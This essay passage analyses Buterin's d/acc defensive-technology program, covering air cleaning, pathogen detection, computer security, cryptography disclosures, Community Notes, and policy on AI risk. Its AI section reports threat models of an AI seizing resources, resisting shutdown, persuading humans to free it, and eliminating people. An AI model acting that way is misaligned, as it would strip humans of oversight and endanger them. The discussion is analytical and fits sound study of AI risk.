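The brake on AI chips resembles an older idea, Merkle's Broadcast Architecture, even more closely. In 2025 Buterin suggested that industrial AI hardware should stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three international bodies. Machines built on Merkle's design would also stop when the broadcast signal stopped. Buterin does not mention Merkle, and many ordinary safety devices use the same principle, so he probably arrived at it independently.

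Buterin differs most from Kurzweil in his emphasis on decentralization, which he traces to the values of cryptocurrency. He describes d/acc as an extension of those values to other areas of technology. He had spent years trying to stop any one company or program from dominating Ethereum, and found that this took constant effort. He also told 80,000 Hours that his distrust of authority had something to do with being from Russia, while his interviewer, who had grown up in Australia, found governments easier to trust.

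## Biological, cyber and information defense in practice, 2023 to 2026

Some of the defenses Buterin recommends, such as air filters, protect against many threats, while others work against only one known threat. The difference matters because, before 2023, remedies for specific threats often arrived late.

| Defense | Does it help before anyone identifies the threat? |
|---|---|
| Air filters and far-UVC lamps | Yes, against most airborne germs |
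| Wastewater monitoring | Only if the laboratory looks for more than one known germ |
| Vaccines | No, although factories and production methods can be ready |
| Sandboxes and formally verified software | Yes, against many unknown attacks |
| Software patches | No, each one fixes a known flaw |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Partly; its designers had one known threat in mind, the quantum computer |
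| Community Notes | No, each note answers a particular post |
| Local power, food and communications | Yes, against almost anything that breaks supply lines |

Resilient infrastructure is the most general item on the list. Buterin thought that tools for living without long supply chains were of little use for attacking others, and he credited the Starlink satellite network with keeping Ukraine connected during the war. But Starlink is an awkward fit for his program because one company controls the satellites and can cut off a region. Solar panels with a battery fit better because their owner can keep using them without anyone's permission.

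### Cleaning the air

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. It damages the proteins and genetic material of viruses and bacteria, but the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine directly into an occupied room. Older germicidal lamps use a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which can injure the eyes, so installers usually aim them above people's heads or put them in air ducts.

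In 2024, Columbia University researchers reported that far-UVC lamps reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 98.2 to 99.9 percent) in a room where staff clean mouse cages. Dirty bedding releases mouse norovirus into the air there, so the researchers could study a natural source of virus while people worked. They compared air samples taken with the lamps on and off. The result is good evidence that far-UVC can clean the air of a real room, but it doesn't show how many infections the lamps would prevent, because mouse norovirus doesn't infect people.

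The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with vapors from cleaning products and furniture to form fine particles. Good ventilation reduces the problem, but the lamps would be most useful in poorly ventilated rooms.

Filters remove germs instead of inactivating them. A HEPA filter catches at least 99.97 percent of particles of the size that is hardest to trap, so its main limitation is how much of the room's air passes through it. If the air mixes well, the concentration of a germ settles at

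*C = G / (V × λ)*

where *G* is the number of infectious particles released per hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *λ* is the number of times per hour that ventilation, filters, light and natural decay together clear the air. Suppose that *λ* is 3 and a filter raises it to 5. The concentration falls to three-fifths of what it was, a reduction of 40 percent. A second filter of the same size raises *λ* to 7 and removes only another 17 percent of the original concentration, so the first filter in a stuffy room does the most good.

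Cleaning the air reduces infections by a smaller percentage than it reduces airborne germs, because people also catch diseases when talking face to face, before the air has time to mix, and in places without filters. A randomized trial published in 2025, for example, tested conventional germicidal ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four homes for older people in South Australia. The researchers switched the units on in one part of each home and left them off in another, then swapped. Respiratory infections were about 9 percent lower with the units on, but the confidence interval ran from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. A second analysis, which followed infections over the whole study, found a statistically significant reduction of about 12 percent.

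That is a modest benefit for people who spend much of the day in their own bedrooms and need close physical care. Offices and schools might benefit more. Still, the evidence that these devices clean the air is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent disease, and their promoters have often treated evidence of cleaner air as proof that the devices prevent disease.

### How partial measures can stop an outbreak

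A measure far too weak to stop an epidemic alone can still be decisive when combined with another. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagined a 2042 pandemic that fades away because buildings already filter their air and 60 percent of people follow a simple protocol. They put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay home if they test positive.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Each case of a new disease infects 3 other people. Cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 percent, so each case now infects 1.8. Then 60 percent of people adopt a measure that cuts their own onward transmission by 80 percent. Across the whole population this removes 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, of the remaining transmission:

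*R = 3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 3 × 0.6 × 0.52 ≈ 0.94*

Here *R* is the average number of people each case infects. The outbreak shrinks because *R* is below 1. The table shows what 100 initial cases would become after ten rounds of transmission if nobody became immune.

| Measures | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Cleaner air only | 1.8 | about 36,000 |
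| The personal measure only | 1.56 | about 8,500 |
| Both | 0.94 | about 52 |

The two measures would contain the disease only if used together. They would work even if 40 percent of people ignored the personal measure, so no one would have to punish them. This is the strongest practical argument for Buterin's hope that better technology can replace compulsion.

The margin is small, however. If only half the people took part, *R* would be 1.08 and the outbreak would grow. It would also grow if cleaner air cut transmission by 30 percent instead of 40, or if each case infected more than about 3.2 people without these measures. Measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, far too many for these measures to contain.

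Even in the successful version, cases fall slowly. At an *R* of 0.94, the number of new cases takes about ten and a half rounds to halve, which is more than seven weeks if a round lasts five days. Buterin's imaginary pandemic disappears in two months, so his measures must push *R* well below 1.

Two of the assumptions are also generous. The 40 percent reduction applies to all transmission, including at home, so if half of all infections happened in buildings with cleaner air, the equipment would have to prevent 80 percent of the infections there. The example also assumes that people mix at random, but those who refuse to wear masks often live and work with others who refuse. Among them, each case could infect as many as 1.8 people while the population average was below 1.

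### Detecting pathogens and publishing vaccines

Infected people shed fragments of viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill enough to see a doctor and even if they never get tested. Laboratories usually look for these fragments with a PCR test, which copies a chosen genetic sequence until there is enough to measure. The test is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only germs that carry the sequence the laboratory chose in advance.

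Sequencing reads many genetic fragments at once and can reveal something nobody was looking for. But almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria and the viruses that infect them. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, a laboratory would have to read about 30 million fragments to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the virus even once, and one fragment might not be enough to recognize it.

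More sequencing detects an epidemic earlier, but with diminishing returns. If cases double every three days, a laboratory that reads twice as many fragments detects the virus only about three days earlier, and one that reads ten times as many detects it about ten days earlier. Ten days matters a great deal in a fast epidemic, but gaining another ten requires ten times as much sequencing again.

In 2024, researchers in Texas tried a method between these two, using molecular probes to capture genetic material from thousands of known viruses and then sequencing it. They found the bird flu virus H5N1 in the sewage of all ten cities they monitored while it was spreading among American dairy cattle. They couldn't tell from the sewage whether the virus came from people, birds or discarded milk, so officials still had to test people and animals to judge the danger. A virus unlike any in the probe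 set would also have been harder to find.

Buterin wanted people around the world to have access to openly published, locally made vaccines within a month of a pandemic starting, ideally as a nasal spray they could give themselves. He listed two projects that his biodefense fund Balvi supported, RaDVaC and PopVax. RaDVaC is a group of scientists who published recipes for a nasal Covid vaccine in 2020 and took it themselves. They never ran a large trial, so nobody knows how well the vaccine protected them.

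Corbevax is better evidence that open vaccines can work. Scientists at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine designed this Covid vaccine without patenting it, and used a yeast-based production method that many manufacturers already understood. The Indian company Biological E ran the trials, won authorization in December 2021 and supplied tens of millions of doses. Publishing the design removed a legal obstacle and a price premium, but the vaccine still needed trials and a large, experienced manufacturer. It arrived a year after the first Covid vaccines.

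Buterin's one-month target is very ambitious, since testing took up most of the 340 days before regulators authorized Moderna's Covid vaccine. If regulators had already approved a production method and seen it work against several related viruses, they might accept a smaller trial for a vaccine against the next one. They would still need some evidence from human trials, because a bad vaccine given to billions within weeks could do enormous harm.

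Open publication in biology could also help attackers, which is why Kurzweil and Joy had both objected to publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. A vaccine recipe usually describes one harmless piece of a virus, so publishing it gives an attacker much less than the full genome would. The risk is harder to judge for engineered viruses that carry a vaccine into the body, because making them takes skills that a weapon maker could also use. Balvi nevertheless insisted that all the projects it funded be open source.

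### Sandboxes and proofs

Buterin admitted in 2023 that computer security was "pretty terrible" but thought people underestimated how much it had improved. One of his examples was sandboxing, which restricts a program to the files and functions it has permission to use. Browsers sandbox web pages, so a malicious page can't simply read the documents on the computer. The attacker needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. QubesOS, an operating system he recommends, extends sandboxing to the whole machine by keeping activities such as banking and browsing in separate compartments.

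Sandboxing is a general defense because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found. Formal verification aims to show that certain flaws do not exist. Engineers write down exactly what the program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a computer checks each step. The proof covers every possible input, while testing tries only some of them.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core that controls which parts of a machine may communicate. Researchers in Australia finished the main proof in 2009, which took about 200,000 lines to cover fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The US military's research agency later used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of its computer, but they could not reach the flight controls from there.

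A program can provably meet a specification that omits something important. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) warns that even a computer-checked proof depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and that judging the formulation often takes a human expert. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world outside the program. In 2018, researchers revealed that common processors leaked secrets through tiny differences in timing, which a proof about software alone would not have caught.

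### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. Buterin gives the example of a person who uses the digital signature in a passport to prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. A website could then block people who open thousands of accounts, and it would not need to collect anyone's name.

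In a simple version, everyone knows the numbers *g* and *y*, where *y = gˣ*, and Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows *x*. They do arithmetic only with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it extremely hard to work out *x* from *y*.

1. Alice picks a random number *r* and sends Bob *t = gʳ*.
2. Bob sends her a random number *c*.
3. Alice replies with *s = r + cx*.
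4. Bob checks that *gˢ = t × yᶜ*.

The check works because *g* raised to the power *r + cx* equals *gʳ* times *gˣ* raised to the power *c*. Bob cannot work out *x* from the reply because he doesn't know *r*. An impostor could prepare a convincing answer for one value of *c*, but Bob chooses *c* at random from a huge range and will almost certainly pick a different one. More elaborate methods let people prove that they ran an entire computation correctly.

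This is close to an ideal d/acc technology because nobody in the middle has to hold the secret. The passport proof still relies on a central authority, though, because the government that issues passports could print false ones. The method above would also fail completely if someone found a quick way to calculate *x* from *y*. Nobody has proved this impossible, but cryptographers trust such problems because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them.

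### Claude Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of the model.

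Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed governments, though some security specialists thought they were overreacting. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but saw no evidence that it would transform real-world attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

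The most careful public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. No other model had ever completely taken over one of the simulated networks, but Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

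The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that advanced models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But Epoch AI pointed out that people were also spending far more on the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

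The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so this result may not apply to neglected software, which has many more flaws to find.

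Together, the two findings are less reassuring for defenders than the number of repaired flaws alone. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after it is patched, and Mythos Preview's clear leap was in turning known flaws into attacks. Once attackers have similar models, they may need only hours to exploit a flaw after its patch is released, while hospitals and small businesses can take months to install the patch. Epoch AI expected that people would have to patch much faster once such abilities were widely available.

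Cloudflare, which protects websites, and Palo Alto Networks also reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This could make sandboxing less effective, because it relies on attackers rarely finding all the flaws they need for such an attack.

The earlier formula for exposure shows how much a head start can help. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after the selected defenders do, the defenders need two months to find and fix a flaw, and most users need another twelve months to install the fix. Those users are exposed for eight months, compared with fourteen without the head start. If users could install the fix in four months, the same head start would protect most of them completely.

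In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI soon followed Anthropic's example. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

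### Does a selective head start fit d/acc?

Project Glasswing is an unusually pure example of differential technology development, because it changed who got a dual-use tool first. It is much harder to call it decentralized. A single company built the model, decided how dangerous it was and chose who would receive it, and those left out could neither vote on these decisions nor appeal them.

There is a good case for the arrangement. Security researchers, including many who work on open-source software, have long reported flaws privately and published them only after a fix was ready. The fixes then protect everyone who installs them, including people with no connection to Project Glasswing. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have been more equal, but it would have helped attackers most, because they can exploit a flaw immediately while defenders have to wait for users to update.

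Members of the chosen group hold a tool for breaking into other people's systems and a growing list of unrepaired flaws. The risk is that these could leak and be used in serious attacks, as hacking tools from the US National Security Agency were in 2017. A head start that lasts for years would also give large companies a permanent advantage over small ones.

A selective release is compatible with d/acc if it is short, if the benefits reach everyone, and if someone other than the company can check whether it works. Project Glasswing did reasonably well at extending the benefits to everyone. It partly met the condition of outside checking, because outsiders such as the AI Security Institute tested the model and some partners published candid results. It did worst at choosing members. An independent body could have reserved places for the volunteers who maintain small but essential programs,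 since a company has little commercial reason to include them.

Open models may offer a less centralized alternative. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, thousands of defenders could search in parallel without asking anyone for access. But recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so AISLE's claim doesn't show that open models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

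### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

A software company can fix one program without changing anyone else's, but when the mathematics behind a cryptographic system turns out to be weak, everyone who uses the system has to switch to another.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. Others could easily check the HAWK result, because anyone could run the code and the attack took only a few hours against a smaller version of the scheme.

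The companies handled their next discoveries differently. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography three days before the announcement.

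Post-quantum systems use mathematical problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the new weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and were not an immediate threat to the public. Even so, they now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. Outsiders judging the danger could reasonably give more weight to that schedule than to the reassurance.

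On December 6, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that the foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money but said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Weak cryptography matters more to d/acc than to most programs, because Buterin relies on cryptography for tasks that others would give to a trusted institution.

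Tornado Cash lets people deposit cryptocurrency and withdraw it later by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. An attacker who could forge this zero-knowledge proof could withdraw other people's money. Formally verifying the program that checks the proofs would not prevent the theft, because a forged proof would pass a correctly implemented check.

Buterin was less reassuring about Ethereum itself. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably Safe’*, reports that he gave this warning the same day about BLS12-381, an elliptic curve that Ethereum uses for the signatures of its validators, the computers that vote on which transactions to accept. An elliptic curve gives another version of the problem of finding *x* from *y*. Buterin thought breaking this one was "maybe within nation-state reach".

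He could not cite a published attack. According to Torpey, he was relying on rumors from people who had been right about earlier discoveries, and he complained that nobody with firsthand knowledge would yet say anything useful in public. His complaint amounts to a call for more open disclosure. Relying on private warnings is a bigger problem for a decentralized system than for a company. A bank can replace its cryptography after a quiet government warning, but Ethereum's thousands of independent operators have to discuss and adopt any change in public, so a warning to them cannot stay private.

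The case for secrecy is also strong. If the companies published a working attack, anyone could use it during the months or years the replacement takes. Even a precise hint could help a rival laboratory find the attack, now that AI has made such searches faster. Attackers can also save encrypted messages today to read later, and no upgrade will protect those messages.

But people can know which systems to replace without knowing how to break them. The companies could name the vulnerable systems and roughly estimate what an attack would cost. They could prove their claim without revealing the method by recovering the secret part of a test key created by outsiders. This would still tell rivals where to look. By December 6, though, rumors were already pointing rivals toward elliptic curves, and ordinary operators had to guess whether the rumors were true. Once such rumors have spread, naming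 the systems and withholding the attack seems the better policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research itself by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They are right, but those attempts must be as strong as the attacks the system will eventually face. In 2023 Buterin took comfort that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars held in cryptocurrency had not been stolen, though for over a decade any successful hacker could have taken it. His reasoning resembles Kurzweil's argument from computer viruses and has the same weakness. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found had been in the mathematics all along, and the money was safe only because nobody who wanted to steal it had found them.

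### How Community Notes scores a note

Information defense has to work even when people disagree about who is deceiving whom. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and others rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

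A simple majority vote would let the larger side win every argument. Community Notes instead tries to explain each rating as a sum:

*rating = μ + leniency of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note)*

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The general level *μ* is the same for every rating. Leniency accounts for raters who approve of almost everything. The last term is large when a rater and a note lean the same way, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program estimates these viewpoints from the ratings alone, with no labels for who is on the left or the right, by finding the values that best reproduce all the ratings together.

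The program also penalizes large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness scores as for viewpoint scores. As a result, the model mostly attributes approval to shared viewpoint when that can explain it. X shows the note only if its helpfulness score still reaches about 0.4.

As a simplified example, suppose that *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

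| Ratings | Viewpoint of the note | Helpfulness | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find it helpful | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| One side finds it helpful; the other rejects it | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| One side finds it helpful; the other doesn't rate it | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

In the last row, every rating is favorable, yet the note gets the lowest score. The model splits the remaining 0.8 between helpfulness and viewpoint, and assigns five-sixths of it to viewpoint because helpfulness carries the heavier penalty. A group of friends therefore can't get a note shown just by approving it in large numbers. The real system adds rules, such as a minimum number of ratings and checks on how reliable each rater has been.

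People with opposing viewpoints can agree on something false, but their agreement seems to be a fairly reliable guide on factual questions. In 2024, researchers led by a team at the University of California San Diego examined 205 notes about Covid vaccines that X had shown and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate. A committed group can still distort the results by rating like the other side until the program misclassifies its viewpoint, or by voting down accurate notes that embarrass its own side.

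### Speed, coverage and effect

The requirement for agreement also keeps most notes from being published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analyzed about 1.7 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. Many were rightly held back, since some notes are wrong and others add nothing.

Accurate notes also often failed to reach all users. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, identified 283 misleading election posts for which someone had written an accurate note. X did not show the notes on 209 of these posts (74 percent) to all users, and those posts had 2.2 billion views. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the exact percentage is disputable. But the system would understandably struggle here, because people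 on opposite sides are least likely to agree about election claims.

The notes that do appear reduce later reposts by about 46 percent, according to a 2025 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford. They studied about 40,000 posts that had attracted proposed notes. To estimate how each post with a visible note would have spread without it, they compared the post with a weighted combination of similar posts that had no visible note.

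Over the life of a post, however, reposts fell by only about 12 percent. The two figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared, another case of deployment lag, here measured in hours. If X showed the same notes after only a quarter of the reposts, and they had the same effect on later reposts, the total reduction would be about 35 percent.

In 2025 X began letting AI programs draft Community Notes, while people continued to rate them. This helps only if writing is what takes the time. A note also has to wait for raters with different viewpoints to find it and agree, and more drafts could leave fewer raters for each one. Using AI programs as raters too would remove that delay, but also the human agreement that gives the notes their authority.

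X publishes the scoring program and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can check that the company follows its own rules. Very few moderation systems allow this, and it makes Community Notes more open than a panel of fact-checkers working in private. But X's owner can still change the formula or switch the system off, and the volunteers who wrote and rated the notes could not stop him.

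## AI as a threat in d/acc, 2023 to 2026

Most of the defenses in Buterin's program protect people from other people, such as hackers, bioterrorists and liars. But he thinks AI itself may become an attacker, and the defense-first writers of 2000 had no good answer to that. Joy had treated AI as one more self-replicating technology, and Kurzweil had hoped people would merge with it.

### Why Buterin thinks AI is different

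In his 2023 essay, Buterin called AI "a new type of mind" that might overtake humans and become the dominant species on the planet. He thought only a few past events were comparable, such as the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. He therefore disagreed with people who play down the danger by calling AI just another technology, like the printing press or the airplane, though he agreed that the pessimists had been wrong about those inventions.

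This comparison weakens the usual case for optimism, because a long history of useful machines is poor evidence about a new kind of mind. But the four events can't support a forecast of either danger or safety, because none of them involved a species designing its own rival.

Buterin relied on an argument known as instrumental convergence, which holds that acquiring resources and protecting itself will probably help an AI achieve whatever goal it has. People use many of the Earth's resources and might try to switch the AI off, so it could have reasons to get rid of them without hating them. Engineers could try to give it the goal of protecting people, but Buterin thought nobody knew how to make that goal hold up in unexpected situations.

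Buterin expected some communities to survive even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but he thought a hostile superintelligent AI might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. The survey is weak evidence, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Buterin was wary of arguments with many speculative steps, but he thought the argument that AI could cause extinction had survived over a decade of scrutiny. That argument does not depend on self-replication, which was central to Joy's case.

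Buterin also worried about a future with friendly superintelligent AI. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, the most common answer by far was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans there live long, comfortable lives, but AIs called Minds make all the important decisions. Buterin thought people in such a world would be little more than pets.

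He doubted that people could stay in charge just by giving machines orders, as they do in *Star Trek*. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and thought most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. The example assumes that the AI wants to be free, which a well-designed AI might not. His stronger reason was that in any competition, groups that let machines decide would tend to outperform groups that insisted on human control, so people might give up control even if no machine tried to take it.

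Buterin's third worry was about human rulers. Dictators have always needed officials to watch the population and soldiers to fight, and these people have sometimes refused. He feared that AI surveillance and robot armies would remove this check, letting a handful of people control a country permanently. This is why he didn't think keeping AI under human control was enough.

### One AI project, many, or a merger

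Many people who worry about AI want a single international project to build it. Buterin noted that such a project could easily become a world government. In his polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by anyone. He asked whether the public might prefer a ban on the most advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and a requirement that developers publish the models that remained legal. Although he only raised the question, it shows that he was considering restraint from the beginning.

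The main alternative was to have many companies build many AIs, so that none could dominate the others. Buterin doubted that this balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network, and its share fell below 45 percent only because community members worked to reduce it. If the balance among superintelligent AIs failed, people might be too weak to restore it.

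He told 80,000 Hours that it matters what kind of growth the AIs have. If the power *x* of every AI grows at the rate *kx*, growth is exponential and a company that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If more powerful AIs also improve themselves at a faster percentage rate, the lead widens. A simple example is growth at the rate *kx²*, which gives

*x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)*

where *x₀* is the starting power. Suppose *k* is 0.1 a year, one company starts at 1.1 and another at 1. After eight years the leader is 1.8 times as powerful as its rival, and after nine years it is 11 times as powerful. No real system could follow this formula for long, because it soon predicts infinite power. But a short period of such growth would be enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

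Buterin therefore preferred that people merge with AI. They would begin with AI tools that they guide at each step, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay in communication between people and machines from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might upload their minds to computers. He wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead this work because the interfaces could read from and write to people's minds.

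The plan keeps people involved in each decision, which makes it less likely that an AI will do something nobody wanted, and it gives developers something to build instead of only telling them to stop. But Buterin's own argument about competition also applies to the merger. If an AI does 99 percent of a task a thousand times faster than a person could, and the other 1 percent is human judgment at ordinary speed, the combination is about 91 times as fast as a person alone, but the AI would be 11 times faster still without the person. A faster connection to the brain doesn't help much if the brain is the slow part. Uploading might solve this, but nobody knows how to do it, and many people would doubt that the copy was really them.

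### The objection Buterin found strongest

In his January 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from people working on AI safety. They agreed that building defenses would be a fine plan if superintelligence were 50 years away. But they thought human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous ones.

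The earlier formula for exposure shows why the threat's arrival date matters. If researchers invent a defense in year 4 and need five years to deploy it, people have it in year 9. That is 41 years early for a threat that arrives in year 50, but three years late for one that arrives in year 6.

Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no strategy for slowing anything down, beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He now considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

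Buterin began with California's SB 1047, a failed bill that would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, but he came to think it was too closely tailored to the technology of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers were moving their spending from training models to running them. Buterin also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe and that governments would exempt them from any safety law.

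### Liability for users, deployers and developers

Buterin's first proposal was legal liability. Liability requires people to pay for the harm they cause but doesn't tell them how to avoid it, so it is less likely than SB 1047 to become outdated. He considered three main groups who could be liable.

| Who pays | Reason to choose them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide what the AI does, so they would want tools that reliably follow instructions | They may be anonymous or unable to pay |
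| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | They have money and influence over safety | People can run an open model without a deployer |
| Developers, who build the AI | They have money and influence over the design | They can't control how others alter and use an open model |

Buterin liked user liability best because it would encourage "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of independent machines. He thought users too poor to pay damages were a smaller problem than they seemed, because AI companies' average customers do have money to lose and would demand safe products. But he accepted that someone with enough resources must have a reason to be careful, so he also supported liability for deployers and developers. As a general principle, he suggested something like a tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use part of it for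 the public's purposes. He also proposed making the owners of hacked equipment liable.

That principle favors open-source developers, perhaps too much. It gives a company a reason to release a dangerous model to escape responsibility for it, even though the release can't be undone.

Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $1 billion, so it has far too little reason to prevent the disaster. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue. Buterin didn't claim that liability would restrain militaries.

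### How the soft pause would work

If he became convinced that liability was not enough, Buterin would want a "soft pause". This is the ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Governments could do this by registering AI hardware and checking where it is, but he also described a more automatic method:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
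2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each issue a digital signature every week.
3. The secure chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every device, so the three bodies can't stop one owner's hardware and let another's continue.

The last feature prevents the kind of exemption that a law ordering companies to shut down could give the army, because the signature works for everyone. Until an emergency, developers would hardly notice the system. Buterin thought the nuisance of connecting every week would also discourage anyone from extending it to home computers.

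Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop the world's AI hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that each body has a 10 percent chance of making the wrong decision, independently of the others. If there is no danger, the chance that at least one refuses to sign is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If there is real danger, the chance that all three wrongly sign is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. The design reduces the risk of missing a necessary pause but causes more needless ones. In practice the bodies would not be independent, since a powerful government could press all three to keep signing.

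The system would also take years to become useful, because existing hardware has no secure chip. If the world's stock of AI hardware doubled every year and all new hardware had the chip, half of the stock would lack it after one year and a quarter after two. A pause could stop 90 percent of the stock after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to adopt the rule in less than two years for a pause to stop 90 percent of the stock in time. The soft pause, Buterin's answer to short timelines, therefore depends on governments acting long before they see an emergency.

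Buterin thought that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid response suggests a lower estimate, since it took almost two years to get a first vaccine dose to half the world's people, even with an urgent effort. A pause of one or two years could be enough to invent new defenses but would leave little time to deploy them.

### Is the soft pause a return to restraint?

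The pause is clearly an attempt to hold back technology. Buterin had written that such attempts "cannot work forever", and he didn't claim that this one would. He called both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expected that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop could probably do five years later. That may be too pessimistic for training the largest models, which takes vastly more computing power than running them. But a pause would do little against a dangerous model that already existed and could run on ordinary computers.

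The soft pause differs from Joy's relinquishment because it is temporary and forbids no knowledge. It is closer to the gene-splicing moratorium of the 1970s, which Kurzweil praised. However, it is not fine-grained, because a laboratory designing vaccines would lose its computing power along with a company building superintelligence, just when people most needed new defenses.

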